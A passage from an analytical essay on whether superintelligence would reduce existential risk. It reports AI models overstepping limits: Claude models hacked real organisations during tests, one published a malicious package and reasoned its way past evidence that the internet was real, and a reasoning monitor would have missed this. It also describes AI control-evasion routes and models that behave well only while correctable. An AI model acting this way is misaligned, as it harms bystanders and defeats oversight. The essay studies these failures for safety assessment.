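Over one century, even a superintelligence that removed every other existential danger would not be worth a transition risk above 7.4%. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is already higher than that. It also allows for the possibility that nobody builds a dangerous system, so the risk if someone does build one should be higher still. If the other dangers continued at the same rate for a thousand years, the break-even risk would rise to 54%. But these estimates are one careful person's judgements, and a small change to either the AI figure or the figure for the other dangers would reverse the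 one-century result.

Tests on weaker AI systems can provide some evidence about *t*, if those systems resemble the eventual superintelligence. Nobody can measure *s* until a benevolent superintelligence exists, and even then a yearly risk of 0.01% would take thousands of years to detect from a record. The time horizon *T* is partly a moral choice, because it depends on how much people care about those who will live long after them.

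### Whether the danger would fall and stay low

Many people who think existential risk is high also think humanity will be much safer if it survives the current dangerous period. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis. The remedy claim is a version of this hypothesis in which superintelligence ends the danger. Thorstad sets out what must be true for any version to matter as much as its supporters think.

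He starts with a world that has a 20% existential risk every century, and counts each century that humanity survives as equally valuable. He then asks how much cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% a century, the cut is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the risk falls only to 1% a century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If it falls to 0.1% but only after twenty centuries, the cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably perish before then. The cut is therefore very valuable only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there.

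These conditions are harder to meet than they look, because even a small annual risk accumulates. A residual risk of 0.01% a year comes to about 1% a century, the least favourable case in Thorstad's table. At that rate, half of all civilisations would be gone within 7,000 years.

Thorstad also points out that pessimists usually blame high risk on powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so their own reasoning suggests that risk will rise. He considers several things that might reverse this and finds none strong enough. For example, uniting all nations would make governments care about everyone's survival, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity could make survival at most about twenty times as important to their governments. Even asteroid defence may add to the risk, and Ord and others oppose research on deflecting asteroids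 because someone who can push one away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

None of this refutes the remedy claim. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, the later version of the paper, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the danger, because it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. He does identify what a defender of the claim has to show.

The reply to Thorstad addresses an argument he left out. Its author thinks a benign superintelligence might become a singleton, a single power with no rivals, and permanently neutralise the other existential risks. The author estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a singleton, space settlement or an unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure should not be 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was just a subjective judgement.

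Suppose that, in the model, superintelligence has a 10% chance of cutting the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.01% and a 90% chance of leaving it unchanged. The break-even transition risk is then 0.9% over a century, down from 8.6% if the cut were certain, and 13% over a thousand years, down from 59%. Over ten thousand years it is still above 99%, because humanity would be very unlikely to survive that long without the improvement. The reply is therefore convincing for people who give full weight to the very distant future, but weak for anyone mainly concerned with the next few generations.

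A singleton's mistakes would also be permanent, because no rival could correct its aims if they were slightly wrong. A defender who relies on a singleton to lower *s* therefore has to allow for this possibility in *t*.

### Aligned systems that spread dangerous powers

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to people. Most arguments about transition risk instead concern a machine that escapes human control. Nielsen asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap, easy to make and able to kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one yet. If one exists, machines that understand nature far better than people do might find it within years. Without them, people might take centuries to find it, or never find it.

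A superintelligence might, in Nielsen's words, "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence". He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking one for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. His real-world example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with sarin gas in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens, largely because its members were not very good at carrying them out.

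An aligned machine would refuse the cultist's request, but Nielsen argues that refusal is an added safeguard, which others can remove or leave out of their own systems. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open AI model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents. He also expects armed forces and advocates of open access to knowledge to want systems without the same restrictions. He concludes that much alignment research speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities without protecting the world from them. In the terms used here, such research lowers *t* but may raise *s*.

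The risk that remains after superintelligence is built depends on how many groups can make a recipe for ruin. Suppose each such group has a one in 100,000 chance of using one in any year. With ten groups, the yearly risk is 0.01%, the residual risk assumed above. With a thousand, it is about 1%, ten times the background risk that superintelligence was supposed to reduce. The break-even transition risk is then negative, which means that building superintelligence would be riskier than waiting even if the transition itself were perfectly safe. Defenders would have to stop 99% of the attempts to bring the yearly risk back to 0.01%.

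The best sceptical answer, as Nielsen presents it, is that humanity would do many things besides aligning single systems. With a superintelligence to help, governments could control the machines that make DNA, screen orders for dangerous sequences, and use the police and intelligence services. This is how people have usually dealt with new technologies, responding to problems as they appear. Nielsen expects this approach to work for a while, but doubts that it will keep working, because institutions need time to adapt and some simple weapons are very hard to defend against.

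Defenders of the remedy claim can also reply that Nielsen is mostly describing machines that serve their owners but refuse some requests. A benevolent superintelligence in the older sense has aims of its own, and might notice the cultist's laboratory and intervene. If it could also stop dangerous successors, as Bostrom and the younger Yudkowsky expected, a thousand groups would never obtain the recipe. But this reply works only if one machine, or a few that cooperate, can watch and overrule everyone else, and many people who want a helpful superintelligence would not accept that. Nielsen's objection is therefore strongest against the plan that sounds most politically acceptable, in which many countries and companies each have an aligned superintelligence that does as they ask.

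### Problems that cannot wait for superintelligence

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues against putting all effort into building superintelligence safely and leaving it to solve every other problem. They accept that an aligned superintelligence could solve some of the challenges that fast technological progress would bring, but think that others would arrive too early for it to help.

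AI that can speed up research but is not yet superintelligent might help people design new weapons before defenses against them exist. To illustrate this pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into one decade. In their scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. If such a period raised the yearly existential risk to 1% for five years, the total risk over those years would be 4.9%, which no later superintelligence could undo.

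Some solutions also become impossible if people put them off. While no country knows who will build superintelligence first, countries might agree to share the power it brings. Once one country has built it, that country has much less reason to share. Slow institutions need reform before events speed up. Early decisions about who owns resources in space, or what rights digital minds have, may also set precedents that are hard to change.

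The danger from supervolcanoes builds up so slowly that waiting a few decades to address it adds almost no risk. A problem can be deferred if it does little harm in the meantime and can still be solved later. Engineered pandemics don't meet the first condition, and the concentration of power doesn't meet the second. This is a difficulty for the claim that superintelligence is a remedy, because these are among the problems people most want it to solve.

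### The best date for people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper reaches much more impatient conclusions than the survival model above, using similar mathematics. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds people would live about 1,400 years. Building it now therefore lengthens the average life if

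(1 − *t*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any transition risk below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. In his simplest model with safety progress, the best time to launch comes when the transition risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

where *m*₀ is each person's yearly chance of dying now (1/40), *m*₁ is the same chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. Someone facing a 10% transition risk should therefore launch at once, although the survival model recommended waiting 23 years with the same 10% and the same rate of progress.

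The two answers differ because they count different losses. Bostrom counts the deaths of individuals, which he puts at 170,000 a day, and in his model 2.5% of the people alive die in each year of waiting. The survival model counts only the end of humanity or of its prospects, a risk of 0.1% a year on the figures used here. An old person's death is a loss that superintelligence might have prevented, but it isn't an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's paper therefore can't show that building superintelligence soon would minimise existential risk, and he doesn't claim that it does. He takes a person-affecting view, which considers only people who already exist. From an impersonal view, which also considers future generations, he found in earlier work that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made existential catastrophe less likely.

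According to the note that opens the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but left it for later work that "might never get done". A commenter below the paper, who appears to be Bostrom, adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

The simple model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population in a year, because most people are still young. Using 0.8% in the formula instead lowers the threshold from 19% to roughly 6%, and someone facing a 10% risk should then wait nearly five years.

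Bostrom considers many factors that change the best delay. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, and allowing for such caution lengthens the delay. So does caring less about the distant future, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor usually shortens the delay. A breakthrough against ageing that did not need superintelligence could lengthen the delay to 50 years, since most people alive today could then survive the wait.

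Bostrom's most useful suggestion is that a pause of some months or a few years could achieve more once the system exists than it would now. He expects safety research to progress fastest when researchers first have the actual system to study, and then to slow down as the easier problems run out. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on developers being willing to stop when they have a finished machine and the most to gain from using it. Bostrom also warns that a pause could come too early, move the work to less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban.

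In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. On Bostrom's model, he has more reason to hurry than a 20-year-old does, but how much he should hurry still depends on the transition risk, about which the two men evidently disagree. Calling the paper an argument for acceleration is also a little unfair, since Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself.

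### Limited AI as a third option

In 2014 the risk researcher Seth Baum named this kind of choice "the great downside dilemma", in which people either use a technology that might destroy civilisation or go without its benefits. His examples include the first atomic test. He argued that the right choice depends on how large the risk is and how bad life would be without the technology. The dilemma is less severe if something safer provides many of the same benefits.

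Limited AI might reduce existential risk without superintelligence. A program that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences doesn't need to outperform people at diplomacy or have plans of its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building and testing AI tools that improve forecasts, help negotiators reach agreements and advise governments, so that they are widely used before progress becomes very fast. Forethought, the research group that published their paper, has also proposed speeding up the AI applications that do most to reduce existential risk.

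Suppose such tools halved the background risk, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, and added no danger of their own. Humanity's chance of surviving a century without superintelligence would rise from 90.5% to 95.1%. The break-even transition risk would fall from 8.6% to 3.9%, because there would be less danger left for a superintelligence to remove. Waiting would also be less dangerous, so a ten-year delay would improve humanity's chance of survival if it cut the transition risk from 10% to below 9.6%, whereas without the tools it would have to cut it to below 9.2%. Every success with limited AI therefore weakens the case for hurrying, though it may still be right to build superintelligence eventually.

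Defenders of superintelligence can object that limited tools would not be enough. Tools for detecting pandemics early may not stop one caused by a well-designed pathogen, and advice about avoiding war helps only if leaders take it. If background risk is rising quickly, a remedy that halves it may soon be inadequate. Limited AI can also help attackers, as Bostrom warns in discussing the spread of biological weapons and swarms of armed drones in the years just before superintelligence.

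It may also be hard to stop at limited AI. A DNA-screening program does little to bring superintelligence closer, but an AI scientist that can design vaccines, run a laboratory and improve its own software does much more. The more dangers people want limited AI to handle, the more general it has to be, and the more of the transition risk it carries.

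## What today's AI systems show about the claim

By December 2026, people could test parts of the remedy claim on working AI systems. Measuring what these systems can do bears on feasibility. Checking whether AI has helped against any danger, and how it behaves when something goes wrong, gives some evidence about effectiveness and benevolence. The year's failed forecasts are a rough guide to timing. Net benefit still can't be tested, because no experiment can compare a world with superintelligence to one without it.

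### Mathematics and codebreaking

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, and it determines how precisely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

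Volunteers checked the proof within a day, so nobody had to take it on trust. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes their checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of definitions. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, not an easier one. Several independent programs then checked every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one of the checkers accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

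In the letter announcing the proof, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge explains that he had the idea of combining two arguments that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks. A post on the blog Grey Enlightenment (2026) points out that he has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, so outsiders can't tell what the proof cost. The proof shows what a leading expert and an AI can do together with a very large budget.

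Anthropic did publish the cost of a smaller result, an attack on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a model called Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

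Several copies of the model worked on HAWK at once, with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

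The model needed more prompting with AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. Cryptographers often study weakened versions of it, and Anthropic asked the model for a better attack on one that uses 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. At first the model kept concluding that the task was impossible. A researcher then sent a few messages with no technical content, telling it to look for something new and hard. Within days it had found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best one known, though still far too slow to use.

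In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) notes that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and extended tools that experts already knew well. This makes the attack less impressive as an invention, but it is good news for anyone who hopes AI will reduce other dangers, because much protective research also consists of applying known tools that nobody has had time to try.

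These results make the feasibility premise much stronger than it was in 2010, when its defenders had to point to chess. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. One of them, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI that may be a separate proof, though he says it has a number of problems. But a superintelligence has to far outperform people in virtually every field, and mathematics and codebreaking are only two of those fields.

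Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including designing better AI. Williams raises the possibility that the skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. They disagree partly about how much of life can be tested. An AI can learn from an enormous number of attempts at a proof because a computer can check each one within minutes. Removing the danger of nuclear war depends much more on treaties than on proofs, and nobody can quickly check whether a peace treaty will last thirty years.

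### A sudden result from steady progress

Almost nobody expected the Riemann proof in 2026. A week before it, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had still been in the 2040s. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that by the end of the year someone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a set of famous questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz says that many people on Metaculus do not update their forecasts regularly, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though not close to 2026.

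In August, Claude had proved a related result. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the interesting zeros of Riemann's function lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Anthropic described the result as a by-product of a failed attempt to prove the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than it had been a week before. That was a fair judgment, since a higher percentage does not lead to a proof and the eventual proof used a different method, but that proof still came three months later, in November.

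Whether this was a jump depends on what one measures. It looks like one if one considers only the hypothesis, on which there was no progress for 167 years and then a complete proof. But AI's mathematical ability had been rising for months. AI settled a fairly well-known geometry problem in May, a Millennium problem about fluids in September and hundreds of smaller questions in October. The proof came when that ability crossed a threshold, much as aeroplanes improved every year before one could cross the Atlantic.

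The missed forecasts weaken the old objection to the timing premise, that AI will arrive too late to help. They also raise doubts about any plan to build ever stronger systems and stop just before a dangerous one. That plan requires people to notice when the threshold is near, and in August well-informed people could not tell that the one they were forecasting was three months away.

### Proteins and ciphers as protection

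To count as a remedy, a superintelligence would have to remove actual dangers, and the 2026 results in this area are more modest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes an attempt to design small proteins that stick to a chosen target. Such proteins are useful in medicine because they can stop a virus from entering cells by sticking to the right part of it. GPT-6.2 worked out protein shapes for five targets by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology programs then supplied the exact sequences and chose which candidates to test.

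According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a laboratory tested 322 of GPT-6's protein designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a program built only for protein design, reported a 19% success rate. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments. If each design succeeds independently at these rates, a laboratory has to test 26 GPT-6 designs to have a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 15 RFdiffusion designs. Eleven extra tests are a small disadvantage for a system that can also read the literature and plan the experiment.

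Binding to a target is an early step towards a medicine. The protein also has to work inside the body without harming it, and somebody has to manufacture it and get it to patients. We can't calculate how much a success rate of 10.9% changes existential risk, because nobody knows how much of the danger from engineered pandemics comes from a shortage of designs and how much from slow trials, too few factories or governments that react late.

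The figures also give some support to the case for relying on limited AI. RFdiffusion can only design proteins, so it carries none of the risk of creating a superintelligence, and its published success rate was higher. That advantage may not last, since 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7% to RFdiffusion's 27.8% on a benchmark scored by computer, without laboratory work.

The HAWK result made people slightly safer because of who found the weakness and when. Anthropic told the designers in June, before anyone depended on the scheme. If a criminal group had found the same weakness after banks had adopted HAWK, it could have used it to attack them. The model's ability would have been the same in both cases, and many criminal groups could raise $100,000.

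Finding weaknesses is also becoming easier more quickly than repairing them is. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found exploitable flaws in almost every program researchers pointed it at, and the people who sort, confirm and fix such flaws are struggling to keep up. If, to use invented numbers, AI let attackers and defenders each find 1,000 flaws a month but the defenders' staff could repair only 200, the number of open flaws would grow by 800 a month, even though both sides had the same AI. Even the harmless attack on weakened AES, which the model discovered in a week, took two researchers nearly a month to confirm.

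AI that is better at discovery than at confirmation and repair may raise background risk before any superintelligence exists to lower it. A defender of the remedy claim can answer that a more capable AI would also do the confirming and repairs. That may happen, and the Lean checkers show how well automated confirmation can work in mathematics, but the risk could still rise in the meantime.

### How the models behaved on the real internet

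No program can check a model's aims the way Lean checks a proof, so people have to infer them from behaviour. The most detailed evidence of 2026 came from accidents. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to this mistake, because the models' written reasoning kept describing their surroundings as a simulation.

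In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and withdrew the earlier interpretation. In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers restarted the model from different points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt that the internet was real. Fresh copies of the same model, shown single pieces of the evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

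Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called this biased reasoning. The other fault was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Two other models did somewhat better. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real, but this may have been luck, since it usually carried on in reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission to attack. It attacked significantly less often when researchers added signs that it did not have permission.

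The assessment found no hidden goals, no attempt at concealment and no cooperation between models. All of them were trying to finish their assigned exercise with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. These findings call for some caution because Anthropic was judging its own product, but it released the worst transcript in full and gave METR, an outside group that tests AI systems, wide access to investigate.

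The models resemble a driver who cares only about getting to the airport and runs over pedestrians on the way. Nothing here suggests malice, but this is still a failure of benevolence, because good aims have to include concern for bystanders. The failure becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable.

The safety checks also did badly. Tests before release gave no warning of a problem this severe, because nobody had thought of an exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its limits. A monitoring system that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. A faulty connection was not always the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave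 Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions there.

### From one generation to the next

Anthropic also ran its newer models through a simulated copy of such an exercise, which gives fairly direct evidence on whether stronger models behave better. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. In a separate test, Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement. Defenders of the remedy claim hope that benevolence will come about in this way, as developers find faults in one generation and change the training so that the next behaves better.

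If AI improves gradually, they can go on doing this for years. Suppose each generation keeps only three-eighths of the harmful actions of the one before, as the fall from 80% to 30% would suggest. Five generations later, the rate would be

30% × (3/8)^5 = about 0.2%

Total harm also depends on how much people use the models. If each generation does ten times as many tasks as the last and the rate of harmful actions falls to 3/8 of what it was, the number of harmful actions is multiplied by 3.75 each generation, and by about 740 after five. A falling rate is enough for a product whose mistakes people can repair, but a superintelligence could make a mistake that nobody can repair.

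The trend itself is also uncertain. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an outlier that behaved unusually badly, so comparing newer models with it exaggerates the improvement. Anthropic is also unsure what the 30% means. In every run where the newer models did something harmful, they had first written, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had also written that its environment was simulated when it was not.

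Good results are weak evidence for another reason, which a little arithmetic shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a system's aims will stay good as it becomes stronger and that it behaves well only while people can correct it. A system of the first kind passes a set of tests 95% of the time, and one of the second kind, which has every reason to behave, passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the aims will stay good is

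0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = about 51%

The probability that the system is good was 50% before the test, and a failure would have lowered it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or 33%. Tests of this kind can reveal a bad system more easily than they can confirm a good one. Ability is easier to confirm than to rule out, because one valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that a system can help to find such proofs, however many attempts failed. This difference explains why the evidence for the feasibility premise has grown so much faster than the evidence for benevolence.

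If AI progress jumps, nobody will have tested the decisive system in any weaker form. Gradual progress does not entirely remove this difficulty. At some point there will be a first system that could overpower its makers if it tried, and until then nobody will have seen how any system behaves in that position. Small steps make it more likely that this system will resemble its predecessor, but nobody can tell from this resemblance whether the predecessor behaved well because of its aims or because it had no choice.

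Researchers could reconstruct the incidents of 2026 because they could read and follow the models' reasoning. People may not be able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning. Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians can still rely on the proof because people wrote and vetted a short statement of what it had to prove, and simple programs checked the rest. If a superintelligence produced an equally long plan for disarming every nuclear power, nobody could check it that way without an equally exact statement of what a good outcome is.

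### What simple models leave out

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that was given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing hardware to do it. An AI, Claude, has now helped to prove the hypothesis without causing any such disaster. This is only weak evidence against Bostrom's fear, which was about a machine that could rearrange planets and had no goal except its task. Claude could not have rearranged planets, so its good behaviour does not show what a machine with that power would do.

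In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask how scientists could investigate the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a powerful enough machine pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. A direct experiment is out of the question, and even indirect ones usually require someone to build a more powerful AI, which increases the risk if there is one. The alternative is theory, which means studying a simplified model of the world.

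They explain the difficulty with an analogy. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model meant to settle the argument can be inaccurate in many ways, but it must include the Moon's motion. If the Moon stands still in the model, the rocket will hit it every time, so the result can't answer Bob's objection.

The argument for extinction has roughly four steps, and each one tells us something that a useful model must contain:

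1. People cannot specify exactly what they value. The model therefore can't treat "happiness" or "harm" as basic ingredients. If the machine simply has one button for helping and another for harming, the problem has been assumed away.
2. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has reason to use everything around it as raw material. In the model, it must be possible to take nearly anything apart.
3. People depend on their surroundings to survive. The model needs an outcome that represents extinction.
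4. A powerful enough machine can get around restrictions. The model needs at least one way of doing so, such as other agents that the machine can influence, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are physical objects within the world, or possibilities that the designer did not foresee.

For the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a useful but untrustworthy robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot from spare parts, or rub out the chalk.

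To prove anything rigorously about such a model, experts must also be able to work out the best strategy for any goal, as they can in simple games. The real world fails only this condition, while toy problems that meet it usually fail several of the others. Because meeting the other conditions makes a model more complicated, Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model rich enough to be informative is too complicated to solve. If so, extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

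Much of this also applies to the promised benefits. A model of the remedy claim would need to include a machine whose idea of "good" might differ slightly from its makers', enemies who adapt to its defences, governments that may turn down its help, and inventions that nobody has thought of. The usual calculations include none of these. In them, a single number, such as a 10% transition risk, stands in for the whole question of the machine's aims, just as the button stands in for helping. Such calculations are useful for working out what follows from an estimate, but not for checking whether the estimate is right.

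Benefits are easier to test in pieces than the worst danger is. A laboratory can try out 322 proteins without endangering the world, and a signature scheme can fail in public before any bank adopts it, but nobody can safely run a small test of whether a superintelligence would take control. Evidence of benefits will therefore build up faster than evidence of the worst danger, even if the danger is large, and people who simply compare the amount of evidence for each will be too optimistic.

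The remedy claim is also about existential risk overall, so establishing it requires showing, at a minimum, that creating superintelligence is not too dangerous. Someone who dismisses warnings of extinction as untestable has no better grounds for accepting an assurance that the risk is small.

The suspicion that no simple model will be enough is unproven. Physicists became confident that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere by using a crude model with pessimistic assumptions throughout. Something similar might be possible for AI if researchers found a quantity that limits what a machine can do or what goals it can have, regardless of its other properties.

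Kovarik and colleagues also allow that people might split the problem into smaller questions and study them separately. Some of these can already be tested by experiment. For example, the fourth step of the argument depends on whether machines get around restrictions in practice. Anthropic's reruns tested one version of that question, and the results were more reassuring for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5.

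## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be measured

Nobody can measure how likely a superintelligence is to be benevolent, or how much it would lower existential risk. Donors, companies and governments still have to decide what to do about superintelligence, and they disagree about how to do so without reliable odds.

### Karnofsky and Beckstead on ungrounded odds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave his opinion of the Singularity Institute in GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the institute was a good place to give money. A reader asked how any charity for people alive today could match one that reduced existential risk even slightly. Another reader pointed out that a charity might cause the end of life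 while trying to prevent it.

Karnofsky replied that most arguments for concentrating on existential risk were "non-contingent", meaning that they would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposed project or the people running it. One example is the claim that a friendly superintelligence would solve every other problem, which would have sounded just as good in 1950, or if the institute's staff had been incompetent. Such arguments can't help a donor choose between projects. Karnofsky preferred projects expected to produce some visible result within a few years, because their supporters would find out if they were wrong.

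He also worried about Pascal's mugging, a problem named after a thought experiment by Yudkowsky. A stranger asks for ten dollars and promises to save a thousand lives by magic. You put the chance that this is true at one in a billion, so the expected benefit is a millionth of a life, and you refuse. The stranger then promises to save 10^15 lives. At the same odds, the expected benefit is a million lives, and by this calculation you should pay. Whatever probability you choose, the stranger can promise enough lives to justify paying. To keep refusing, you would have to lower the probability as fast as the promise grows, and nobody can judge probabilities that precisely.

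Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who shared some of these worries, answered with a comparison to voting. In some American swing states, a single vote has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody considers voting a case of Pascal's mugging. An effort with the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point would reduce the risk by one in a billion in expectation, saving about seven lives among the seven billion people then alive. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do that much. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, because millions of other people vote and few work on existential risk.

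Karnofsky objected to cases where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, and where the only support was a story. He did not object to small probabilities themselves, and would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion early deaths if he trusted the figure. The voting example does not answer his objection, because researchers can estimate the chance of a tied election from polls and past results.

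Beckstead also answered that people can often be sure of a lower bound on a probability even when they can't give an exact figure. Someone may have no idea how likely the copper market is to do very well in thirty years, but be confident that the chance is at least one in a thousand. That person should accept any bet on copper doing very well that would be worth taking at known odds of one in a thousand. Beckstead thought the odds of many existential risks were also above some low threshold, and added that ignoring those risks was a choice too. Karnofsky was not persuaded. He could not comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any threshold, however tiny, though he agreed that someone confident it exceeded 0.01% should reach a different conclusion.

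Beckstead was right that people can put a lower bound on a danger without measuring it. But this does not give a lower bound on a project's net benefit, because the project may also do harm. If a project has at least a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, a donor still needs to know that its chance of causing one is smaller. Supporting the remedy claim likewise requires a lower bound on the benefit and an upper bound on the transition risk. The upper bound is much harder to find, because it requires ruling out ways of failing that nobody has thought of.

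Karnofsky still held his position in January 2012, but by 2016 he had moved from sceptic to advocate of work on the dangers of AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once been puzzled that so few relevant experts seemed concerned. He had guessed that they had good reasons, such as the possibility that AI might remain a tool that answers questions and never become an agent that acts. As he got to know AI researchers, he concluded that no established field had expertise in the subject, so the experts' lack of concern meant much less than he had thought. He had also become more hopeful about projects that get little feedback, after reading about philanthropists who achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning. He announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make a larger "bet" on this cause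 that year than on its others.

Nobody had measured the probability in the meantime. Karnofsky had changed his mind about what justifies acting without a measurement, and he wrote that he was not certain he was right to change it. His new position concerned the dangers of AI, so it does not directly support the claim that a superintelligence would remove other dangers.

### Multiplying the premises

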